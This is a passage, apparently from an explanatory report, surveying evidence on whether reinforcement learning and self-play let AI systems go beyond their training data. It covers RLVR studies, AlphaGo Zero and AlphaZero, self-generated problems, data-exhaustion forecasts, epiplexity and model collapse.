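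Training on problems that already combine skills works better. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems so that solving the second required the answer to the first, trained models on the pairs, and tested them on chains of three. A model with 4 billion parameters solved 69% of the chains, compared with 40% after ordinary reinforcement learning. A model with 30 billion solved 78%, compared with 58%. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on combined tasks also improved the separate skills.

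It is less clear whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills when it has no experience of doing so. A 2025 study by Yuan and colleagues found that it can, but *Select and Improve* (2026) found that it can't, at least for chains of algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. If the fine-tuning data included chains of two problems, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five. Reinforcement learning brought no improvement when the data included no chains, even though the model could solve each problem separately. The results may differ because Yuan and colleagues started with a large pretrained model, which had probably already seen many combinations of skills.

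How well models learn to combine skills also depends on how the parts fit together. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models on Countdown, a game in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 3, 5, 7 and 2 can make 40 as $(3+5)\times(7-2)$, which splits into two halves, or 28 as $3+5\times(7-2)$, where each operation contains the next. After reinforcement learning, models solved games with more numbers than they had trained on and used arrangements they had never seen. They learned balanced arrangements, like the one for 40, first and remained unreliable on those where the nested part comes last, like the one for 28.

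### A strategy that was not in the training data

Abdulsalam and colleagues give the clearest demonstration of a new strategy. They invented a small language of letters and rewriting rules, in which one rule might turn *ae* into *c* and another might turn *bc* into *a*. They trained a model from scratch to predict chains of single rewrites. The model then had to reduce a long string to one letter within 256 tokens, and its reward depended only on the final letter and on writing the steps in the right format. In the harder problems, single rewrites would have exceeded the token limit, so the model could succeed only by taking shortcuts.

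The base model failed all 1,024 attempts at each of the 32 hardest problems. The trained model solved problems of this difficulty within 16 attempts, although it had trained only on easier ones. The researchers knew every rule, so they could check how the model solved them. It first got better at single rewrites, then began to merge them, for example by turning *bae* straight into *a*. It reused these merged steps on new problems. The pretraining data contained no merged steps.

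A comparison with rejection fine-tuning, a simpler method, helps explain why this worked. In rejection fine-tuning, developers keep only the successful attempts and train the model to imitate them. This improved the model faster than GRPO at first, but then stalled. An attempt can reach the right answer despite an invalid step, and a model trained to imitate that attempt learns the invalid step too. GRPO also trains on the failed attempts. If an invalid shortcut occurs in one of four successful attempts and three of four failed ones, GRPO makes it less likely overall.

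The model still needed suitable pretraining data. When the researchers changed the data so that reductions seldom followed one another, the model never reliably learned to merge them, even with as many reductions in total.

The researchers repeated the test by having Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model with 4 billion parameters, simplify logic circuits. Before reinforcement learning, it rarely solved circuits that needed shortcuts, even with 1,024 attempts. Afterwards, with 16 attempts, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 circuits at four increasing levels of difficulty. It also used a shortcut it had never seen or needed in training, replacing "X or (exactly one of Y and Y)" with X, since the part in brackets is always false.

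Reinforcement learning can produce a procedure that was not in the training data and that the base model would almost never output. These procedures are modest, because they only merge sequences of known steps into single steps. But mathematicians do something similar when they turn a long derivation into a lemma that they can use in one step, and this makes longer proofs feasible.

### Tools and teachers

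A model that can look things up while it works has another way to reach new answers. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, it must first search for the director's name and then look up that person. A model limited to one search per attempt can't make the second search, however many attempts it gets. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) therefore measure PASS@(k,T), the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds when each attempt allows at most $T$ rounds of tool use.

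Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 200 questions and allowed it 64 attempts with five rounds each. On 100 questions that needed two searches in sequence, the base model solved 77 and the model trained by reinforcement learning solved 81. A version trained to imitate expert solutions to the same 200 questions solved 73. Performance did not change on mathematics problems, which were not in the training data and allowed no searches.

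Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning enlarges what such agents can do, but the numbers are too small to establish this. The trained model solved five questions that the base model missed, and missed one that the base model solved. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in five. The comparison with imitation is more convincing. The model trained with reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the model trained by imitation missed, and missed one that the imitation model solved, which would happen by chance about one time in fifty. According to the paper, reinforcement learning mainly improved how the model used its search results and had less effect on which searches it chose.

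Another approach is to help the model with problems it fails on every attempt. Cai and colleagues let each model try every problem up to 256 times and sorted the problems by how many attempts the first success took. They chose twenty problems at or just beyond the limit, had a teacher model write solutions, and fine-tuned the model on them. Then they applied GRPO to problems in a suitable range of difficulty, and repeated the whole cycle three times. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by half a point.

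That is a large gain from about sixty worked examples. But the teacher could already solve those problems, so the method does not show what a model could do on problems nobody has solved. Without solutions to teach from, developers could still choose problems at the edge of the model's ability, or let the model set its own, as some self-play systems do.

### What changes inside the model

If RLVR mostly brings out existing abilities, a small change to the base model should reproduce much of its effect. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested this on 120 AIME problems with a model of 4 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning had raised its pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers let the base model write the solutions, but wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed, they used the trained model's choice. These substitutions affected about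 4% of the tokens and recovered 90% of the gain. Forcing the base model to begin its answer with "Alright", as the trained model usually does, alone recovered 35%.

With 256 attempts each, the combination of the two models also solved 67.5% of problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. Much of the loss of variety in RLVR may therefore be unnecessary for the gain in accuracy.

Training may have added a good deal to the base model despite the 4% figure, because one token can change the whole course of a solution, and the combined solutions were nearly twice as long as the base model's own. The researchers also tried to sharpen the base model directly, with a method that favours complete answers to which the model already assigns high probability. This helped on easier problems, but on the AIME it was no better overall than always taking the most probable token. In this test at least,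 RLVR changed some of the model's token choices at points that affected the solution, rather than simply making the base model's most probable answers more frequent.

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, instead examined the network's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity down into features that people can often interpret. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, a short period of reinforcement learning mainly strengthened features for arithmetic symbols, new steps and the format of the final answer. When the researchers strengthened these features in the base model by hand, the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5% to 19%, about the same as after reinforcement learning. The share that was correct regardless of format changed much less, so most of the apparent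 progress came from presenting answers in a form the grading program could read.

Longer training had a larger effect. After another 2,000 steps, the share of correct answers, regardless of format, rose from 30% to 41%. This supports the argument for prolonged training and suggests that studies of short runs may partly measure how fast a model learns the answer format.

### When gains beyond the base model appear

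Researchers have shown such gains when pretraining left room for improvement, the model already had the necessary components, and it succeeded often enough during training to learn. A model that never succeeded needed easier problems of the same kind or help from a teacher. The gains were usually small or absent on problems like those in the pretraining data. All these experiments used tasks with a verifier, and tasks without one raise separate difficulties.

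A model trained with RLVR directly on an open problem in mathematics is likely to fail every attempt and learn nothing. But a developer can instead train it on thousands of solved problems. The model can then become more reliable at the steps these problems share with the open one, or learn to merge those steps into longer ones. Whether this is enough to solve the open problem depends on how much of the missing proof consists of such steps, which nobody can know before seeing the proof.

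Most of this evidence comes from small open models, with between 100 million and 32 billion parameters. Outsiders can't repeat the comparisons on the leading systems, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not normally release the versions of their models from before reinforcement learning. Those companies can also afford longer training on more varied problems. This training could produce more new strategies, as the work on prolonged training suggests, but their pretraining also covers more, which leaves less room for gains on familiar kinds of problem.

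## Self-play and learning from experience

A language model learns nothing from a problem it fails on every attempt, so reinforcement learning needs a steady supply of problems of the right difficulty. In a two-player game, a program can provide that supply by playing against itself. Its opponent is always about as strong as it is, and most games have a winner even when both sides play badly. DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, used self-play to build programs that play Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) better than any person, and it trained the later ones without any human games.

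### How AlphaGo Zero learned

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points and try to surround more territory than the opponent. AlphaGo Zero (2017) began with the rules of Go and a network whose weights were random. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a loop of four steps:

1. The network looks at a position and outputs a probability $p(a)$ for each move $a$, along with an estimate $v$ of who will win.
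2. A tree search uses these outputs to explore possible continuations, 1,600 of them for each move, and counts how often it tried each move.
3. The program picks a move according to those counts. It plays both sides in this way until the game ends and the rules determine the winner.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities move closer to the search's choices and its estimates closer to the actual results. The next games use the improved network.

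The search improves on the network because it looks ahead. At each position, it follows the move with the highest value of

$$Q(a) + c\,p(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(b)}}{1+N(a)}$$

Here $N(a)$ is the number of times the search has tried move $a$, $Q(a)$ is the average evaluation of the positions it reached through that move, and $c$ is a constant. The second term favours moves that the network rates highly and the search has rarely tried. As the search tries a move more often, $Q(a)$ counts for more.

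Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B only 5%. Most early continuations start with A, but the few that start with B lead to better positions, so the search returns to B more often. If B ends up with 1,100 of the 1,600 visits and A with 400, the search recommends B with a probability of 69% and A with 25%. Training then pushes the network towards those numbers by minimising

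$$(z-v)^2 \;-\; \sum_a \pi(a)\log p(a) \;+\; c'\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $z$ is the game's result (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss), $\pi(a)$ is the search's recommendation, and the last term discourages large weights $\theta$.

The middle term is the same cross-entropy loss that language models minimise in pretraining. AlphaGo Zero also learns by imitation, but it imitates its own search, which plays much better than the network alone. On the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games, the finished network scored 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it.

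The program also mixes random noise into the network's move probabilities at the start of each search, so it sometimes tries moves to which the network assigns very low probability. A language model trained with RLVR usually explores only through the randomness of its own sampling.

### With and without human games

The first AlphaGo programs began by learning to predict the moves of human experts and then improved through self-play. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues compared them with AlphaGo Zero:

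| Program | Human games in training | Elo rating | Notable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Yes | 3,144 | Beat European champion Fan Hui, 2015 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | 3,739 | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1, 2016 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4,858 | Beat top professionals 60–0 online, 2017 |
| AlphaGo Zero | No | 5,185 | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11, 2017 |

AlphaGo Lee had trained for several months, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it after 36 hours of training. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won a match against it 100–0. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master after 40 days of training and 29 million games.

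Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, write that the method is stronger because the limits of human knowledge no longer constrain it. The matches don't quite establish this. AlphaGo Master, which lost to AlphaGo Zero, used the same learning algorithm and type of network, but it had hand-designed features as well as training on human games, so its defeat can't be attributed to the human games alone. In a cleaner comparison, the researchers trained an identical network only to predict human moves. It started out stronger and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day. Self-play therefore outperformed imitation, but it is less clear whether starting from human games does any lasting harm.

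AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard corner sequences that professionals had worked out over centuries, then came to prefer variations that professionals had not known. Human beginners learn early about ladders, simple chases that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training.

Its successor, AlphaZero, applied almost the same algorithm to chess, shogi and Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training and the shogi program Elmo in less than two. In matches of 100 games, it beat Stockfish with 28 wins and 72 draws, Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses, and the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 to 40. Training was this short largely because 5,000 specialised processors generated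 the games. A single one would have needed more than two years to generate the games for those four hours of chess training.

The algorithm was general, but the researchers used it to train a separate network for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess can't play Go well.

AlphaZero needed an enormous amount of computation to find all this knowledge, but it didn't need to observe the world, because the rules of each game already implied it.

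### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

A chess program might beat people by calculating further, even if it has no concepts that are new to them. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) therefore looked for new chess concepts inside AlphaZero and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity. For a given position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with lines it rejected, and looked for the simplest vector $v$ that separated them:

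$$\min \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^{+} \ge v\cdot z_t^{-} \;\text{ for every step } t$$

where $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the network's activity at step $t$ of the chosen and rejected lines. The vector then stands for something that increases along the chosen line, such as control of space.

Most of these vectors were useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them. They selected for concepts that an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from example positions and apply to new ones, which removed 97.6% of the vectors. They then dropped 27.1% of the rest because activity from human games could account for them just as well as activity from AlphaZero's games.

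Four grandmasters, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, first solved puzzles based on a few of the surviving concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's own solutions to those puzzles and solved a new set. Converted from percentages, their scores were:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

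One puzzle involved provoking a pawn move with a bishop, which is an old idea. The researchers were surprised by a follow-up in which White gives up the queen for two lesser pieces and then goes on developing. Players have long sacrificed queens, but usually for an immediate attack. Many of the concepts similarly combined familiar ideas in situations where they go against human principles. Such recombination can still produce something that the best players in the world had missed.

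Schut and colleagues call this "machine-unique knowledge" in the peer-reviewed version of their paper, published in 2025. Their experiment is some of the most direct evidence that a program has learned something people did not know, but it was small. The grandmasters' correct answers rose from 13 of 52 to 24 of 52, which is more than luck would usually produce. But the second set of puzzles may have been easier, and the researchers describe no comparison group that solved both sets without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. An answer also counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the grandmasters may have improved partly by learning its style. Some lessons failed. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the training, but missed it in another puzzle on the same concept afterwards.

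What AlphaZero knows also overlaps heavily with what human players know. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found that many human chess concepts could be read from its network, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. Those concepts must therefore come more from the game itself than from human players' habits.

### What self-play misses

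Programs that learn by self-play can also have surprising gaps. For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs to find weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, which learned by self-play. Their programs won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. They won by leading KataGo into serious blunders rather than by playing Go well. People could learn the strategy and win with it unaided. It also worked against other leading Go programs, and training KataGo to resist it did not remove the underlying weakness.

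No opponent could do this to a perfect player, but self-play only approximates perfect play, most closely in the positions that two copies of the program tend to reach. If neither copy ever pursues a certain odd plan, neither learns to answer it, and random noise in the choice of single moves is unlikely to produce a whole plan. Games against human beginners would have exposed the program to some of these odd plans.

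So a program can find strong moves that no grandmaster knows and still make mistakes that an amateur can exploit. Those mistakes don't make its discoveries false, but they are a reason to check each discovery separately instead of trusting it because the program usually wins. Mathematics has an advantage here because a proof checker examines every step of a proof. A gap in a program's training might stop it from finding a proof, but the checker would still reject an invalid one.

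### Why games are a favourable case

A program that knows the exact rules of a game can work out what would follow from any move without playing it for real. It can also play very quickly. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games of Go in three days, which would take a person playing ten games a day over 1,300 years. Because the rules settle the result of each game, the program never learns from a wrong score.

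Medicine has none of these advantages. A chemist cannot calculate exactly what a new compound will do in the body, a clinical trial takes years, and its result may be ambiguous. Silver and Sutton concede in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that the game-playing programs never advanced from closed problems with one precise reward to open-ended problems with many vague rewards.

Formal mathematics resembles a game in that it has exact rules and proofs can be checked with little computation, but it has no opponent to keep the difficulty at the right level. A system that learns mathematics by trial and error therefore needs a large supply of problems, including some easy enough for it to solve.

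### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof combines a pretrained language model with AlphaZero's learning algorithm. It writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program can verify each step. According to Silver and Sutton, it began with around 100,000 formal proofs that mathematicians had written over many years, and its reinforcement learning algorithm then generated a hundred million more.

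The problems still came largely from people. DeepMind used another language model to translate problems from ordinary mathematical writing into Lean. This gave AlphaProof far more problems to train on than mathematicians had formalised by hand.

In the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest. A separate system solved the geometry problem, and together they earned a silver-medal score. People had first translated the problems into Lean, and AlphaProof took up to three days on some of them, while the contestants had nine hours for all six.

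During the contest, AlphaProof also generated variations on the problems and kept learning from its attempts at them until it could solve the originals. The variations partly substitute for an equally matched opponent, because some may be easy enough to learn from when the original problem is too hard.

### Language models that set their own problems

Researchers have tried to train language models without any human-written problems. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao and colleagues had one model both invent programming puzzles and solve them. The model might get a short program and its input and have to work out the output, or get the program and its output and have to find an input that produces it. Running the program showed whether a puzzle was valid and whether an answer was right.

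The model earned a reward for inventing puzzles that it could solve only sometimes. A puzzle that it solved in two of eight attempts earned 0.75, one that it solved in six earned 0.25, and one that it always or never solved earned nothing. This pushed the difficulty of the puzzles towards the edge of the model's ability, much as playing an equal opponent keeps a game of Go challenging. A programming model with 7 billion parameters gained about ten percentage points on average across mathematics and programming tests. Gains of this kind could still come partly from the model becoming more reliable at problems it could already solve, as the pass@k comparisons suggest.

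*R-Zero* (2025), by Huang and colleagues, went further and removed the verifier. One copy of a model wrote mathematics questions, and another answered each of them many times. Training treated the most common answer as correct. The first copy received the highest reward when about half of the second copy's answers matched the most common one.

Training the model on its own majority answers improved results on mathematics tests for a few rounds. But as the questions grew harder, the share of majority answers that were correct fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third, and in longer runs the gains eventually reversed. A majority vote does not remove errors that most of the answers share, and without an outside check the model learns them.

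*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the work that followed and describes the same danger more generally. When a model writes its own tasks and judges its own answers, its task-writing, answering and judging can adapt to one another while performance on independent tests stalls or declines. The tasks may also become less varied. The survey sorts methods into five levels by how much people must still provide during training. At the highest level, the model's skills, tasks, rewards and environments all develop together. Yang and colleagues present this level as an ideal and add that people would still supply objectives, initial data and tools.

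The most important thing people supply is the pretrained model. AlphaZero could start from random weights because two players who move at random still finish a game, and one of them may win. A language model with random weights produces strings of unrelated tokens. Hardly any would run as a program, let alone pose a sensible puzzle, so the model would have almost nothing to learn from. "Zero data" in this research means no human-written training problems, but the models had already learned mathematics, programming and English from text that people wrote.

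### The "Era of Experience"

In a 2025 essay, Silver and Sutton propose a way to combine the breadth of language models with AlphaZero's ability to make discoveries for itself. They argue that high-quality human data is running out and that progress from imitating it is slowing. They also object to rewards based on human ratings. If an expert rates a proposal before anyone has tried it, a system can't learn the value of an idea that the expert underrates. For example, AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol astonished the commentators, who might well have rated it poorly, but AlphaGo won the game.

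Silver and Sutton propose that AI systems learn continuously, over months or years, from the results of their own actions. Rewards would come from measurements of the world instead of experts' opinions. For example, a health assistant could learn from a user's heart rate and sleep, and a system that designs materials could learn from their measured strength. The user would still choose the goal. A second network would translate that goal into a mix of measurements and adjust the mix if the user was unhappy with the results. Silver and Sutton also want systems to build their own models of how the world responds to their actions, and to find ways of reasoning that are more efficient than human language.

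The essay's objection to expert ratings is sound, but it overstates the case against human data. The chess models trained only on human games surpassed the players they imitated, which counts against the essay's claim that systems built around human judgement cannot go beyond existing human knowledge. Existing human data also logically implies new theorems, yet the essay lists them with new technologies and scientific breakthroughs as things that human data cannot contain.

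Silver and Sutton's essay uses "experience" in two senses. AlphaProof's experience consists of attempts at proofs, and the checker's verdicts on them contain no information about the physical world. The health assistant's experience consists of measurements that nobody had before. Only the second kind can supply knowledge that requires new observation, and it has few of the advantages that made self-play work. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that physical experience takes time and that a drug designed with AI still needs trials.

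Sleep and heart rate are also much noisier rewards than the result of a game. If a user sleeps better after the assistant suggests a walk, the cause may have been the walk, a quiet week at work or cooler weather, and the assistant can't replay the week repeatedly to find out which.

### Ventures built on the idea

Silver is pursuing this programme at Ineffable Intelligence, his company in London. According to The Decoder, he wants it to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest first funding round in Europe. Of the six cofounders who joined by September, three had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, a program that beat leading players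 of the video game StarCraft II. The company confirmed the hires but declined to comment further, and Kahn reports no technical results. The money and the team show that investors take the idea seriously, but they are not evidence that it works.

The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) describes Sutton's own design, OaK, short for "options and knowledge". The system would notice features of its surroundings and set itself a small problem for each, as a baby does when it tries to make a toy repeat a sound. By solving the problem, it would learn a way of behaving (an "option") and what that behaviour leads to ("knowledge"). It could then build more complex features and problems from these. If this worked, a system could set its own problems without first learning from human text what a problem looks like.

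Sutton said he could not yet show large-scale examples of OaK. The main obstacle is still that new learning tends to overwrite old, and networks can also gradually lose the ability to learn. He said researchers had needed a solution for 40 years, and some promising methods were only now being developed.

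## When a model can learn from synthetic data

Silver and Sutton proposed learning from experience partly because they think high-quality human data is running out. Developers already supplement human text with synthetic data, which a model or a program can produce in any quantity. It isn't obvious that a model can learn anything new this way, since the data comes either from a model that learned from human text or from a program that people wrote.

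### How much human text is left

In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) estimated how much public human text exists and when training would use it all. For the paper's 2024 update, they used Google's index to measure the searchable web. The index holds about 250 billion pages, each with about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token is about four bytes. Allowing for uncertainty in each figure, their central estimate is 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% range of 130 to 2,100 trillion.

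Only 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text seemed good enough to train on. But developers can train on the same text several times, which the researchers estimated could have the same effect as up to five times as much text. With both adjustments, the effective stock is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range of 100 to 1,000 trillion, according to *Will we run out of data?*, a summary of the paper by Epoch AI, the research institute behind it.

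The largest training sets of 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, they would reach 300 trillion in just under four years. The paper itself forecasts full use between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. The forecast is a few years old, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual review of the field, still cites it.

The forecast assumes that developers keep using text as they have so far. According to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), web text grows by about 3% each year while the computation spent on pretraining quadruples, so developers have good reason to get more from each token. In the paper's experiments with only 200 million tokens, larger models and combinations of several models did as well as the usual method would have done with an estimated five times as much text.

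The share of web text written with AI is also growing. For *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026), Pew Research Center ran detection software on 490,000 English-language pages. It found signs of AI authorship in about 9% of recent .com pages, compared with about 1% of .edu and .gov pages, and in more than a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. That last figure covers only pages that carry a publication date, which are 10% to 15% of the sample and, as Pew notes, not a random subset. Developers who collect new web pages will therefore train on synthetic text even if they don't intend to.

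### The objection from information theory

A theorem called the data processing inequality seems to make synthetic data pointless. Let $W$ be some fact about the world, $X$ the human data that bears on it, and $Y$ anything produced from $X$ alone. Then

$$I(Y;W)\;\le\;I(X;W)$$

where $I(X;W)$, the mutual information, measures how much knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $W$. Suppose a hospital's records leave a perfect reasoner 50% sure that a drug works. A program could use the records to generate a million simulated patients, but these could not tell that reasoner anything more about the drug.

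The objection is correct for knowledge that requires new observation. Nobody could have derived the mass of the Higgs boson from the physics papers of 1990. But the theorem assumes an observer who has already drawn every conclusion that the data allows. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that this assumption fits AlphaZero badly. The rules of chess and the learning algorithm are both short, and together they determine the trained network, apart from some random numbers. An observer with unlimited computation would gain almost nothing from seeing the network, but grandmasters improved by studying its moves. Similarly, a mathematical proof adds no information to the axioms in this sense, although people may need centuries to find it.

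Finzi and colleagues use pseudorandom generators to show that the amount of information in data depends on how much computation the observer can do. A pseudorandom generator is a program that might stretch a 128-bit key into a billion bits that look like coin tosses. An observer with unlimited computation could try all $2^{128}$ keys, so for that observer the long string contains only 128 bits of information. Anyone who can't do that has to treat almost all of the billion bits as unpredictable. Their general proof assumes that secure generators exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved. A fixed procedure can therefore increase the amount of information for an observer with limited computation. In this example, though, the added information is noise, which a model can't learn anything from.

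### Measuring what a limited learner can extract

Finzi and colleagues therefore separate noise from structure. They consider every program $P$ that can assign probabilities to the data $X$ within a time limit $T$, and pick the one that gives the shortest total description:

$$P^*=\arg\min_P\Big\{|P|+\mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 \tfrac{1}{P(X)}\big]\Big\}$$

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the number of bits needed to record the data using the program, which is small if the program predicts the data well. The *epiplexity* of the data is the length of the best program, $|P^*|$, and its time-bounded entropy is the second term for that program. Coin tosses have high entropy but almost no epiplexity, because no program beats "guess 50–50". A string of alternating zeros and ones is low in both.

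Nobody can search through all programs, so the researchers estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. The simpler of their two methods plots a model's prediction error during training and measures the area between this curve and the final error. The area is small if the model learns everything at once or never learns anything, and large if the model keeps improving for a long time. The second method is more rigorous but slower, and its estimates are usually several times smaller. Both methods give mostly the same ranking of which data has more structure.

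They tried this on elementary cellular automata, in which each cell in a row is either on or off. At each step, a fixed rule sets a cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. Language models received a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later.

| Rule | Behaviour | Unpredictable content | Learnable structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Regular | Low | Low |
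| 30 | Looks random | High | Low |
| 54 | Complex, partly predictable | Medium | High |

The three rules are equally short and take the same amount of computation to run, but only rule 54 kept giving the models something to learn. The starting rows were random, so any structure the models found came from the computation.

The order of the data matters too. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games with either the moves or the final position written first. When the moves come first, the model only has to track the pieces to predict the final position. When the position comes first, the model has to work out how the game could have reached it, and this order had higher estimated epiplexity. Yudkowsky's list of multiplied primes has the same asymmetry because it puts each product before its factors. Finzi and colleagues conclude that synthetic data should be generated with a process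 that is hard to run backwards.

Epiplexity measures how much structure a model absorbs, but Finzi and colleagues caution that this structure may not help with a given task. Some recent evidence suggests that the caution is needed. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) tested training a language model on synthetic patterns before English. The patterns included nested brackets and a richer kind of cellular automaton, whose update rule is a random neural network. Earlier work had reported that training on these automata made models better at predicting text.

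Stern and colleagues reproduced a 5.4% improvement in perplexity with the original settings. When they changed the random numbers from which training starts, the model without synthetic data improved more and the gap closed. When synthetic data had to share a fixed computing budget with English, it never lowered the model's error on English text. Even with only 100 million tokens of English, training on them repeatedly worked better than using synthetic data. When the synthetic stage was added on top of the budget, it helped models that had 50 or 100 million tokens of English, but the advantage had disappeared by a billion.

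The models also forgot the patterns once they moved on to English. Mixing the patterns in throughout training prevented the forgetting but didn't significantly improve the models' English. So a model can learn a lot from a cellular automaton that doesn't help it with English. To be useful, synthetic data probably has to resemble the intended task more closely than these patterns resemble English.

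### Model collapse

A language model is the obvious source of data that resembles human text. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, studied the model collapse that happens when each generation of models trains on the output of the one before. First the rare parts of the original distribution disappear, and later the output narrows until it has little in common with the original.

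The normal distribution, or bell curve, provides a simple case. Draw 100 numbers from a normal distribution with variance 1, fit a new normal distribution to them, draw 100 numbers from that one, and repeat. Maximum likelihood, a standard way to fit a distribution, estimates the variance as the average squared distance from the sample's own mean $\bar x$:

$$\hat\sigma^2=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar x)^2,\qquad \mathbb{E}[\hat\sigma^2]=\frac{n-1}{n}\,\sigma^2$$

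The numbers lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so with $n=100$ numbers per generation, the variance estimate is on average 1% too low. This error compounds, and after 100 generations the expected variance is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, of the original. With $n=10{,}000$, it would still be 99%.

Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ corrects the 1% bias and keeps the expected variance at 1. But Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still shrinks to zero in the long run with probability 1. The average stays at 1 because a few runs have a very large variance. After 100 generations, the median run's variance is about 36% of its starting value with the correction and about 13% without it.

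Rare items are lost even faster. An item that makes up 1% of the data has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 100. If it is absent, and the next model only reproduces the frequencies in its sample, that model will never produce it. In text, the item could be an unusual word or a minority opinion, such as Copernicus's system in the library of 1633.

Shumailov and colleagues repeated the process with a language model of 125 million parameters, fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles. The first version had a perplexity of 34 on real text, and later generations, trained only on generated text, were 20 to 28 points worse. When each generation also saw a random 10% of the original articles, performance fell only slightly. They generated text by searching for the most probable continuations, which favours common phrasing and so probably sped up the narrowing. Sampling at a low temperature would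 also give the next model less varied text to learn from.

### Keeping the original data

Developers keep their old data when they train a new model. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested the effect of keeping old data by training series of small language models on simple children's stories. The error on real test stories rose when each generation's stories replaced the previous ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to all the earlier data, including the original stories.

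They also analysed a case simple enough for exact mathematics, in which each generation fits a linear formula to noisy data from the formula before it. If the first model's error counts as 1, the error after $n$ generations grows as follows:

| Training data | Error after $n$ generations | After 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Latest synthetic data only | $n$ | 100 |
| Latest synthetic data only, in ever larger amounts | $1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1n$ | 5.2 |
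| Original data and all synthetic data since | $1+\frac1{2^2}+\dots+\frac1{n^2}$ | 1.6 |

The sum in the last row never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64, however many generations follow. By the hundredth generation, the newest data is only a hundredth of the total, so its errors hardly affect the result. The middle row shows that a larger dataset is not enough without the original data.

Image models fared slightly worse. With accumulated data, the faces they generated still varied in broad traits such as gender but lost details such as glasses, and the error still rose slowly. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a finding that a model trained on the accumulated mixture can perform worse than one trained on the real data alone. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) lists adding fresh human data in every generation as another remedy.

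These results make the mixed web less alarming, because the old human pages remain available. But avoiding collapse only means that later models do not get much worse. A model can get better from synthetic data only if something picks out the good parts.

### Why checking helps

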